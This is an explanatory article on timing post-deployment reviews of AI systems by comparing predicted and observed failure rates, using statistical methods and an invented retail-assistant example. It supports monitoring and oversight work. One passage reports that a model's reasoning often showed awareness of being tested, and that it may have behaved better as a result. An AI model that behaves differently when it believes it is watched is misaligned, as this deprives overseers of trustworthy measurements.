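# Setting post-deployment review intervals by comparing observed behaviour with pre-deployment predictions

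## Why the timing of reviews can depend on predictions

A post-deployment review is an examination of an AI system that people are already using. It can lead to a change to the system, a new limit on what it may do, or the loss of its permission to operate. The review interval is the time or amount of use allowed between two reviews. An interval that is too long leaves a deteriorating system in use, while one that is too short makes staff spend their time on reviews that find nothing.

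A developer can set the interval between reviews according to how well it predicted the system's behaviour. Before release, the developer writes down how often the system will fail in some defined way, or how fast its performance will decline. After release, the developer measures the same thing and compares the result with the prediction. If the two agree, there is some reason to think that the developer understands the system and that the next review can wait. A large gap is a reason to review sooner, at least until somebody has found the cause.

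AI developers have begun to publish such predictions and check them. But the rules for setting a review date from the gap between predicted and observed behaviour come mostly from older fields, above all metrology, the science of measurement, where laboratories must decide how often to recalibrate their instruments. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of more than 250 participants in three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025. It lists several of their questions as having no agreed answer: what the right cadence is, whether events or the calendar should set it, and how often to re-evaluate a system.

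### An invented example, and the terms it needs

A retailer puts an AI assistant on its customer-service page. The assistant sometimes tells a customer that a refund has gone out when it has not. Before release, the retailer predicts that this will happen in 10 of every 100,000 conversations. After release, a grader (a person or program applying a fixed rule for what counts as this failure) checks 100,000 conversations a month and finds 18 failures in the first month.

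The retailer, the assistant and all the figures are invented for use in the later calculations, but the order of magnitude is realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes a way to forecast failure rates for chat models, also uses a rate of 10 in 100,000 as its illustration. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

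The grader's monthly work is *monitoring*, the continuing collection of data on a system in use. Rao and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement after a system goes into at least partial operation. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates collecting data from review, which can lead to changes. The link between the two is easy to leave out. One workshop participant complained that it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly.

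*Exposure* is the amount of use over which the grader counts failures, in this case 100,000 conversations. Eighteen failures would be alarming in 1,000 conversations but very few in ten million. Exposure can also set the review interval in place of calendar time, so that a review is due after a certain number of conversations and a busy system reaches its review sooner than an idle one.

The *tolerance limit* is the highest failure rate at which the system may keep running without action. It is a decision about what is acceptable, whereas the prediction is a belief about what will happen. Suppose the retailer tolerates 30 false refund messages per 100,000 conversations. The observed rate of 18 is then acceptable, even though the prediction was poor. If the retailer had predicted 40 and observed 40, the assistant would have been unfit for use despite the accurate prediction.

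A *trigger*, finally, is an event or a measured value that brings a review forward.

### Calendar, event or evidence

The simplest arrangement is a fixed calendar. AASHTO re:source, which assesses construction-materials laboratories in the United States, says that a single interval for all equipment is easy to remember and schedule and requires little expertise from staff. It also warns that faulty equipment may be in use between checks, so that the laboratory may have to recall its reports, and that sound equipment may be calibrated more often than necessary. Both problems arise because the laboratory does not use what it learns at each check to choose the date of the next one.

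In a second arrangement, a review follows an event, such as customer complaints, the supplier replacing the underlying model, or a monthly count passing a threshold. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted "deviation thresholds", measured from a baseline, to trigger corrective action or a review. ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), a joint text of the international bodies for laboratory accreditation and for legal metrology, describes a similar method for laboratories. A "black box" checks a few critical parameters of an instrument daily or more often, and the instrument goes back for full calibration only when it fails the check. This saves a great deal of work, but the guidelines note that the instrument may be failing on a parameter the box does not measure. Likewise, a grader that checks for false refund messages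 would miss an assistant that had started to invent delivery dates.

The third arrangement is an interval that changes with the evidence. It begins with an estimate. ILAC and OIML ask the laboratory to judge, for each instrument or group of instruments, how long it is likely to stay within its maximum permissible error, which is metrology's version of a tolerance limit. That estimate is already a prediction, and the guidelines expect it to be wrong fairly often. Instruments may be less reliable than the laboratory expected, people may use them differently, or they may drift so little that a longer interval would add no risk. Each of these has an obvious counterpart in a deployed AI system. ILAC and OIML therefore recommend neither the "engineering intuition" behind the first interval nor any scheme that keeps intervals fixed without review. (They have since revised the text; the Spanish version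 of the new edition is ILAC and OIML's *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022).)

AASHTO re:source also notes a weakness of adjustable intervals. In the simplest version, each adjustment depends on a single check, which can be misleading.

A review schedule can combine fixed time limits with adjustments based on evidence. NIST's *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019) offers model wording for a laboratory's own rules, under which standards are calibrated every year, but the interval can be extended to at most five years if control charts, past calibrations and comparisons with other laboratories support it. NIST also names bad reasons for changing the interval, including a lack of money for calibration and the loss of competent staff, which are also familiar reasons for postponing audits.

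### From prediction to the next date

Tying the interval to a prediction takes six steps, after which the cycle begins again.

1. **Predict.** The developer states the expected rate of a defined failure and fixes the rule for recognising it. The retailer writes down 10 per 100,000 and what counts as a false refund message.
2. **Release.** Customers start to use the system. The developer records which version they are using, and how much.
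3. **Measure.** The grader applies the same rule to real conversations. A stricter or looser rule at this point would create a gap by itself.
4. **Compare.** The developer asks whether the difference between the prediction and the observed rate is larger than chance would readily produce.
5. **Explain the gap.** The prediction may have been wrong from the start, the assistant may have changed, its customers may have changed, or the grader may be making mistakes.
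6. **Set the next date.** The developer lengthens, keeps or shortens the interval and writes the prediction for the coming period.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give a detailed public example of the earlier steps for large language models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had unreleased OpenAI models answer the next turn of real past conversations, fixed a grader for each kind of failure, and used the failure rates in those answers as predictions. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic and scored the predictions. They traced many of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and production environments. Their procedure ends with scored predictions, so the sixth step has to come from elsewhere.

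The fifth step is easy to skip but probably should not be skipped. The next review date depends mostly on whether the released model is getting worse. An error that arose in the simulation is a fault in the forecast and gives little evidence either way.

### Failure rate and degradation hazard

A system that fails often does not necessarily need frequent reviews, because its *failure rate* is different from its *degradation hazard*. The failure rate is the number of failures per use, such as 18 false refund messages per 100,000 conversations. The degradation hazard is the chance, per month or other unit of time, that a system now within its tolerance limit moves outside it.

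Two assistants have the same limit of 30 refund errors per 100,000 conversations. Assistant A makes 25 every month, on a model that nobody changes. Assistant B makes only 5, but its supplier replaces the model without notice, and the retailer estimates a 4% chance each month that a replacement pushes B over the limit. If nobody reviews B for six months, the chance that it has exceeded the limit by then is 1 − 0.96⁶, or about 22%. For A, the chance is close to zero. B therefore needs much more frequent reviews than A, even though its error rate is a fifth of A's.

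A review of A would find very little, because the rate is already known and will be the same in March as it was in December. An objection that 25 is too many would be an argument for a stricter limit or a better assistant, and more frequent reviews would not settle it. Similarly, a cook whose kitchen scale always reads two grams heavy can subtract two grams and has no need to test the scale every week.

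*MIL-HDBK-1839A*, a US military handbook on calibration, defines the calibration interval as the longest time an item may go between calibrations and still achieve its target reliability (the probability that it stays in tolerance throughout). The size of the item's error enters this definition only through the tolerance. The reliability target is a choice. NIST asks for 99% where a component contributes more than 25% of a measurement's uncertainty, and 95% where it contributes between 1% and 25%. The interval rules determine how to turn a hazard and a target into a number of months.

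The failure rate still matters. Assistant A is close to its limit, so a modest drift that would be harmless at 5 per 100,000 would take it over the limit at 25. Assuming that a rate is constant also requires evidence, and the available evidence for language models suggests that rates change. Williams and colleagues compared how much failure rates changed during one model's deployment with how much they changed when a new model replaced it. For the typical category of failure, the change within one deployment was larger, although the largest jumps came with new models. They warn that OpenAI was changing system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) and making other adjustments during these periods, so nobody can attribute the changes to the models or their users alone. This warning matters less for the timing of reviews than it might seem, because a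 changed system prompt can also take a system out of tolerance.

A missed prediction is indirect evidence about the hazard. If the refund error rate has been 18 per 100,000 since the first day, the retailer misjudged the level and can correct the prediction without concluding that the assistant is deteriorating. Some caution is still reasonable, because the retailer may have misjudged the hazard too. If the rate started at 10 and climbed, the assistant is moving towards its limit and the next review should come sooner. The retailer can't tell from one monthly total which of these happened, or whether nothing is wrong and the month was unlucky.

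### How much a count of 18 can show

Even if the prediction is exactly right, the grader will not find 10 failures every month. The usual way to describe this variation is the *binomial model*, which assumes that every conversation has the same small chance of failure and that no conversation affects another. It gives the probability of every possible number of failures in a fixed number of conversations. When there are many conversations and the chance of failure is small, the *Poisson model* gives almost the same probabilities and needs only the expected number of failures. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation, is the square root of that number, or about 3.2 for 10 expected failures.

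Under the Poisson model, an assistant with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce between 4 and 17 failures in about 97.5% of months and 18 or more in about 1.4%. The first month is therefore unusual, but possible, if the prediction is right.

A *confidence interval* is a range of possible true rates calculated from the observed count, using a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated uses. For 18 failures in 100,000 conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 10.7 to 28.4 per 100,000. This range excludes both the predicted rate of 10, which is just below it, and the assumed limit of 30, which is just above it. On this evidence, the retailer probably predicted too low a rate, but the assistant is probably still acceptable.

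If the retailer makes 18 failures a trigger, it must also expect *false alarms*, which are reviews brought forward even though the true failure rate matches the prediction. The chance of a false alarm is 1.4% each month, so the chance of at least one in a year is about 16%. With a higher threshold, the retailer would have fewer false alarms but miss more real deterioration.

These figures assume that failures are independent and that the prediction is exact. Real traffic can break the first assumption. An outage in the payment system might produce a dozen false refund messages in one afternoon, and monthly counts would then vary more than the Poisson model allows. No prediction is exact, either. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its own forecasts, so half of them missed by more than that. If the retailer's forecast was low by that factor and the true rate was 15 a month,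 18 or more failures would occur in about one month in four. Eighteen failures therefore justify spending an afternoon reading the transcripts, but they are rather weak evidence for shortening the interval.

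## What a pre-deployment prediction must state, and how one is made

The retailer's prediction of 10 false refund messages per 100,000 conversations is incomplete. It defines the failure but has no margin of error or dates, and it leaves open whether to count a message that another program catches before the customer sees it. Two people could check the prediction against the same conversations and disagree about whether it came true.

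To be checkable, a prediction must specify the failure category, the unit of exposure, the population of users, the time window, the grader, the safeguards in place and the uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a language model released in April 2026, contains a forecast that specifies most of these. OpenAI estimated that its grader would mark about 56 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.5 as potentially violating its harassment policy.

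| Part of the prediction | OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Failure category | Potential violation of the harassment policy |
| Unit of exposure | One conversation turn with a GPT-5.5 output |
| Users | Those in recent traffic of an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Time window | "A particular point in time", with no period set for a later check |
| Grader | An automatic labeller |
| Safeguards | The model alone, without OpenAI's other protections |
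| Uncertainty | A warning of sometimes significant biases, with no range beside the 0.056% |

### How the wording affects a later check

Suppose somebody checks the forecast by counting conversations instead of turns. If every conversation has ten turns and the turns fail independently, about 560 conversations in 100,000 will contain a violation. That is ten times the published figure, even though the forecast was exactly right. In practice violations probably cluster in the same conversations, so the true factor is between one and ten, and nobody can calculate it without turn-level data.

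Excluding other safeguards from the forecast can lead a checker into a more dangerous error. OpenAI expected the rate in production to be lower than its forecast because further protections act on the model's output. Suppose these protections stop half of all violations and the model's own rate turns out to be 112 per 100,000. Users then receive 56 per 100,000, which matches the forecast even though the model produces violations at twice the predicted rate. A fair check has to measure the model's output before the other protections act on it.

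It also has to cover the same kind of user. In the research behind these forecasts, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out enterprise accounts, temporary chats and anything with a file attached. They describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled, so a rate measured across all of OpenAI's products would describe a different population. The period matters as well. They sampled from a long stretch of past conversations, and later suspected that using only the most recent ones would have worked better.

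A later check must also use the same grader and surrounding procedure as the prediction. Less than three months after GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the company had changed its simulation pipeline too much to validate the GPT-5.5 estimates fairly. OpenAI said it would prioritise such checks in future cards.

The new card also has a harassment forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the new family. That is less than a sixth of the figure in GPT-5.5's card. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new pipeline, it found no significant change in harassment, so most of the drop presumably came from a change in how OpenAI measured it. Lengthening the review interval because of the drop would have been unjustified.

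### Rates, bounds, directions and curves

The 0.056% is a *point rate*, a single expected value. This is the most useful kind of prediction for setting a review date, because reviewers can measure how far the observed rate is above or below it.

An *upper bound* commits the developer to less. Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic at or above about 3 in 100,000. One new behaviour at that rate or higher would have refuted it. However, an upper bound cannot reveal changes that stay below it. If the retailer had predicted only that there would be fewer than 30 false refund messages, a rise from 5 to 18 would not have contradicted the prediction, even though somebody scheduling reviews would want to know about it.

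A *direction of change* is a prediction that the new system will fail more or less often than the old one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared simulations of the new and old models so that errors common to both would largely cancel. It predicted 40% more violations involving sexual content, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and roughly 40% fewer unacceptable answers about mental health. The statistical test for these findings allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category, and OpenAI did not correct for the number of categories. If ten categories had not changed, the test would still flag about one of them on average.

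The direction of a difference between two models is easier to establish than the rate for either one. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and counted actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. Its monitor flagged 34 for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the Poisson model, the 95% intervals are about 43 to 88 per 100,000 tasks for Astra and 106 to 169 for Sol. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference, but the upper end of Astra's interval is about twice the lower end.

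Astra may also have received fewer flags because it recognised more often that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. Its reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed the cases in which either model showed this awareness and still found about 57% fewer flags for Astra. That makes this explanation less likely, although a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and the filter would miss those cases.

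Reviewers cannot compare a prediction with a tolerance limit if it gives only the direction of a change. Even a predicted increase of 40% is not enough without the starting rate. It could mean a rise from 10 to 14 or from 25 to 35, and with a limit of 30, only the second needs action.

A *degradation curve*, finally, predicts how the failure rate will change as the system ages. It needs a different method, described further on.

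### Why scores on hard prompts are not rates

Developers publish many more test scores than forecasts, but a test score can differ greatly from a forecast. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model avoided harassment 82.2% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult conversations. The 17.8% failure rate is more than 300 times the predicted rate of 0.056%.

Both figures can be correct. OpenAI built the difficult set around cases its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. To predict a deployment rate from such a score, a developer would also need to know what share of real traffic resembles the test, which the test does not measure, and how often the model fails on everything else. If the model failed only on conversations like those in the test, they would have to make up about 3 in every 1,000 turns to produce the predicted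 rate.

The selection also distorts comparisons between models. Prompts collected because they defeated an old model tend to make a new one look better by comparison. OpenAI notes this effect in one of Astra's tests, where the two older models scored worse partly because the prompts had been designed to break earlier models. Hard prompts are therefore a doubtful guide even to whether a rate will rise or fall. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Williams and colleagues found that hard prompts gave the right direction 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while deployment simulation gave the right direction 92% of the time on the same categories.

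A developer can try to predict a new model's real failure rate from its hard-prompt score by plotting earlier models' scores against their real failure rates. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, but simulation came closer to the real rate in six of nine categories. Hard prompts remain useful for a different purpose, which is finding serious failures that ordinary users seldom provoke.

### Multiplying a probability by the volume of use

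The simplest way to make a prediction is to estimate how often the system fails per query and multiply by the number of queries. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses this formula for language models:

expected failures = number of queries × probability of failure per query

Broadwater estimates the probability by giving a model the same prompts repeatedly, because a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on another attempt. He presents the formula as a first approximation that assumes independent queries. If failures cluster, the counts vary more, but the expected number stays the same. The formula's main weakness is that it requires the probability to be a true average over real traffic.

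The retailer might have made its prediction by first testing the assistant on 2,000 questions about refunds. Suppose the test produced 4 false messages, a failure probability of 0.2%. If 5% of the 100,000 conversations each month concern refunds, the retailer should predict 0.2% of 5,000, or 10 failures a month. Applying the 0.2% to all 100,000 conversations would give 200, a large overestimate, because most customers ask about something else.

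The same calculation gives the missing margin of error. Because there were only four failures, the 95% interval around that count is wide, from about 1 to 10. Multiplying both ends as before gives a predicted range of 3 to 26 failures per 100,000 conversations. The 18 that the grader found in the first month are well within that range. If the retailer had recorded the range along with the prediction of 10, the first month would not have surprised anyone, but a good deal of real deterioration could also have gone unnoticed within a range this wide.

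The result also depends on the definition of failure. Broadwater gave each model 90 risky prompts 100 times. GPT-OSS 20B produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while Gemma 3N produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. Counting gibberish as a failure therefore raises the forecast for GPT-OSS 20B by about 6,100 failures per 100,000 queries and leaves the forecast for Gemma 3N almost unchanged.

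And if a test finds no failures at all, the formula predicts none, however many people go on to use the system.

### Extrapolating to behaviour that the test never showed

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses that last problem. A test set usually has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. A query can come close to producing a bad output without doing so, and the paper uses such near misses in a small test to predict how bad the worst query will be in a large deployment.

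They measure closeness by a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one randomly sampled answer to that query shows the behaviour. One answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, but a hundred answers to the same query might show that it occurs 2% of the time. When the behaviour is producing a fixed harmful sentence, they can calculate the probability directly from the model without sampling. The forecast then takes four steps.

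1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). A higher probability always gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find *S*, the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a line here if the scores belong to a broad family of distributions with what is called a Gumbel tail.
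4. Extend the line. In a deployment of *n* queries, the worst one should be about a 1-in-*n* case, so set *S* to 1/*n*, read off ψ, and convert it back into a probability.

In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) and the highest is 1 in 100 (10⁻²). Making the sample ten times larger has moved the exponent a third of the way to zero, and extending the straight line means assuming that each further tenfold increase will do the same. At 10,000 queries the exponent is −1.33, so the worst query has an elicitation probability of about 5%. If real use reaches 100,000 queries, the exponent is −0.89 and the forecast for the worst query is about 13%, although no query in the test exceeded 1%.

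Jones and colleagues use the same line to derive the share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability, and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment shows the behaviour. That chance is useful where a single failure would be intolerable, but it is not a failure rate, so a developer could not compare it directly with a monthly count.

The test of the method used 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and compared forecasts from small samples of these with results from larger samples. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk of the worst query in 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been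 very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

An error of a factor of ten would be too large for the retailer, who needs to distinguish 10 failures from 30. It may be acceptable to a developer who wants to know whether a behaviour absent from testing is likely to occur at all.

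The prediction depends mainly on test queries and real queries coming from the same distribution. In these experiments they did, because both samples came from one pool. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, but they note that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, which would reduce the mismatch without removing it. The fitted line is also fragile because it rests on only ten data points.

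Jones and colleagues also suggest, as an extension they did not try, that a developer could keep tracking the highest elicitation probability after release and forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The developer could use that forecast to set the review interval. In the invented example, a developer unwilling to accept any query with an elicitation probability above 5% would schedule the next review at about 10,000 queries.

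### Estimating a degradation curve

All the methods so far treat the failure rate as constant. To predict how it will change as the model ages, a developer can train a model on records from before a certain date and test it, without retraining, on each month that follows. The developer then repeats this from other starting dates and averages the failure rates at each age, so that one unusual season does not determine the result.

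In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard kinds of machine-learning model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and found that performance declined with age in 91% of cases. The decline was often uneven. Some models worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, so monthly figures may not give warning of a failure. These were small models trained for one numerical task each, so the 91% figure is weak evidence about chatbots.

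A company that buys a language model can't retrain it from a dozen starting dates, but it can do something similar by keeping an old version of its assistant and running it on conversations from each later month. The version has to be old because last month's training data may already include the price changes and new products that would have caused an older model to make errors.

Suppose the retailer does this and finds that failures start at 10 per 100,000 and rise by 2 a month on average, but by 4 a month in the worst trial. The average curve reaches the tolerance limit of 30 after ten months, and the worst curve reaches it after five. Both are valid predictions, and the choice between them depends on the retailer's reliability target. Neither applies once the supplier replaces the model, because the failure rate then jumps to a different curve.

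### Attaching a threshold to a safety claim

A prediction is more useful when it is clear in advance what follows if it fails. Engineers of self-driving vehicles can make this clear using a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its claims rest on narrower claims and ultimately on test results and assumptions. Developers who follow UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, attach *safety performance indicators* to these claims. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means that the claim no longer holds as written.

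This differs from an ordinary performance figure, which can be disappointing without contradicting anything. This also lets a developer monitor the assumptions behind a prediction, not only the prediction itself. The retailer's forecast assumed that 5% of conversations concern refunds. If a product recall pushed that share to 15%, the assistant would make 30 false refund messages per 100,000 conversations and reach the limit, even though the assistant itself had not changed. An indicator on the share of refund conversations, with a threshold of 10%, would bring the review forward while the failure rate was still acceptable. That share would also be much easier to measure than the failure rate, because refund conversations are far more common than false refund messages.

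Safety cases have traditionally been finished before release and seldom revised. A *dynamic safety case* stays connected to data from the working system, so that when an indicator crosses its threshold, people know which claims they must re-examine. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) proposed this for advanced AI models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. Their design combines the indicators of UL 4600 with partly automated checks of the argument, and they applied it to a template for models that might assist in cyberattacks. It has no record of use. They acknowledge that the original argument may be wrong, in which case every indicator can stay within its threshold while the system does harm that no claim covered.

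## Measuring the failure rate after release

To check a prediction, the developer needs an observed rate, which is the number of failures the grader finds divided by the exposure it examined (the *denominator*).

There is no standard procedure for measuring the failure rate after release. For the NIST report AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues held workshops and reviewed 87 papers. They found wide agreement that developers should monitor systems in use, but few validated methods and no settled vocabulary. Workshop participants said that it was often unclear what to measure, and that they lacked baselines and *ground truth*, meaning reliable knowledge of what the correct output would have been. One asked whether anybody had assessed the monitoring tools on the market, and another called the uncertainty of monitoring results "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The report collects opinions and does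 not test any methods, and its literature search stopped in June 2025. Several papers published since then on grader error make some of the uncertainty in monitoring results measurable.

### Sampling with a known denominator

The retailer's grader checks every conversation, so the denominator is the number of conversations that month. A larger operator has to take a sample. Every conversation in the period should have the same chance of selection, and the operator should choose the period before seeing the results.

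Williams and colleagues drew about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from a two-week window that opened a week after the release. They had registered this window before the release. Language models graded only the last answer in each conversation, so the denominator of the failure rate is the number of last answers, and earlier failures did not count.

The precision of the result depends on how many conversations the grader checks and hardly on their share of the traffic. The table assumes a true rate of 10 per 100,000 and a grader that makes no mistakes.

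| Conversations graded | Failures expected | 95% interval if exactly that many turn up, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.3 to 56 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 4.8 to 18 |
| 700,000 | 70 | 7.8 to 12.6 |

People can't grade 700,000 conversations as a language model can, but they can save effort with *stratified sampling*, which means sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for it. The retailer could concentrate on the 5% of conversations that concern refunds. An employee should expect to find 0.1 false refund messages in 1,000 conversations chosen at random, but two in 1,000 refund conversations. Multiplying the rate among refund conversations by 5% gives the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for failures too rare to appear in a uniform sample, though they have not yet tried it. The retailer should still read some of the other conversations,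 because the calculation is correct only if they contain no false refund messages.

### Why complaints and incident reports cannot replace a sample

The retailer cannot work out the failure rate from the number of complaints unless it knows what share of affected customers complain. Suppose 30% of the customers who receive a false refund message complain, so ten false messages produce three complaints. If the retailer adds a button for reporting problems and the share rises to 60%, ten false messages will produce six complaints, although the assistant is no worse. The retailer can only learn this share by measuring the failures in some other way.

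People who complain also differ from those who don't. A participant in the NIST workshops expected only unhappy customers to answer pop-up surveys, and Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that some affected people don't know they can report a problem. OpenAI tests its models' factual accuracy on conversations that users have flagged for errors, and warns that these conversations are especially error-prone and don't represent its traffic.

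Public incident reports have the same defects and some of their own. Each database has its own definition of an incident, companies have little incentive to report, and one participant observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The number of reports could therefore double just because journalists became more interested in the subject.

Complaints are still worth reading. They can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had defined, and one serious case can justify an immediate review whatever the failure rate. They also provide a rough test of the grader. If staff confirm 20 complaints about false refund messages and the grader flagged only 12 of those conversations, the grader is missing many of the failures that customers notice.

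### How grader errors change the observed rate

A grader can miss real failures or flag acceptable outputs. Its *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs it does not flag. When failures are rare, even a small loss of specificity can add many false flags compared with the number of real failures, because almost all outputs are acceptable.

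Suppose the retailer's prediction is exactly right and 100,000 conversations contain 10 false refund messages. A grader with 90% sensitivity finds 9 of them. If its specificity is 99.99%, it also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other 99,990 conversations, or about 10, so it reports 19 failures in total. The 18 it reported in the first month are therefore about what the retailer should have expected if the prediction was correct.

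Suppose an update to the language model behind the grader lowers the grader's specificity to 99.98%. The grader still finds the 9 real failures, but it adds 20 false positives and reports 29 failures in total. That is just below the tolerance limit of 30, even though the assistant has not changed.

GPT-5.5 scored badly on a test for hateful content, but OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. OpenAI also saw an apparent rise in fabricated facts compared with GPT-5.4. It suspects that the software that removes personal details from conversations causes false positives, which may affect the two models differently. If so, some of the difference between the models is measurement error.

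### Correcting the rate

If the retailer knows how often its grader errs, it can work backwards from the reported rate. The reported rate is the sum of the failures the grader catches and the acceptable outputs it flags by mistake:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

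true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 18 reported failures per 100,000, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.99%, the corrected rate is 0.00008 / 0.8999, or about 8.9 per 100,000. Perfect specificity would give 20 per 100,000, while a specificity of 99.98% would give −2.2, an impossible rate. So the correction is useful here only if the retailer knows the specificity to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

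The correction works better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The study applied the correction to more than 65,000 pairs and set the result to zero whenever the reported rate was below 3.2%, the rate that false positives alone would produce. The specificity came from only 94 dissimilar pairs, 3 of which the model wrongly judged similar. To show that a grader wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 acceptable conversations, the retailer would need to test it on about 30,000 of them and find no false positives.

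When failures are rare, it takes less work to have an employee read every flagged conversation, since the grader flags only about 19 a month. This removes the false positives. If 9 of the 19 are real failures, dividing 9 by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 10 failures a month. The sensitivity is still uncertain, but an error in it changes the estimate much less than an error in the false positive rate would. If the sensitivity were really 80%, the estimate would be about 11.

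If the retailer's prediction is a forecast of what the grader will flag, as OpenAI's are, the grader's errors affect both the predicted and observed rates. These errors roughly cancel, provided that they have not changed, so the comparison needs little correction. But the tolerance limit concerns real failures, so the retailer has to correct the observed rate for the grader's errors before comparing it with the limit.

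### When the grader meets a different model

A grader's error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined the effect of measuring these rates once and reusing them to compare two models. It summarised the grader's quality as *J*, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one no better than guessing. On biology questions, one grader had a *J* of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Reusing one set of error rates for both models could rank the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

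Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model. This is good advice for benchmark scores, but J is too coarse a check for rare failures. When the specificity of the retailer's grader falls from 99.99% to 99.98%, J falls only from 0.8999 to 0.8998. But if the retailer still uses the old specificity to correct the 29 reported failures, it gets a rate of 21 per 100,000, about twice the true rate. A grader therefore needs retesting whenever the supplier replaces the assistant's model, and the test should concentrate on conversations the grader flags.

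### Combining machine labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. The grader labels everything, people label a small random sample, and the difference between them on that sample corrects the total:

estimate = grader's rate on all conversations − (grader's rate − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the retailer also counts unhelpful replies, a much more common failure. The grader flags 12% of all 100,000 conversations. Staff label a random sample of 1,000 conversations and find 95 unhelpful replies. The grader flagged 125 in the same sample, so it overcounts by 3 percentage points. The estimated failure rate is 12% − 3%, or 9%.

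The gain is in precision. With human labels alone, the uncertainty comes from which conversations happened to be in the sample. Here it comes mostly from how often people and the grader disagree. If they disagree on 50 of the 1,000 conversations, the three methods give these results:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 9.5% | ±1.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 8.9% | ±1.6 points |
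| Prediction-powered inference | 9.0% | ±1.4 points |

Staff would have to label about 1,700 conversations to get the same precision without the grader. The order in the table reflects a general result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. The paper also studies a tuned version, PPI++, which gives the grader less weight when its labels predict the human ones poorly. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, even with poor graders. PPI++ needs fresh human labels for each model, and the proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that the human-labelled conversations are a random sample of the same traffic, which rules out using only conversations that drew complaints.

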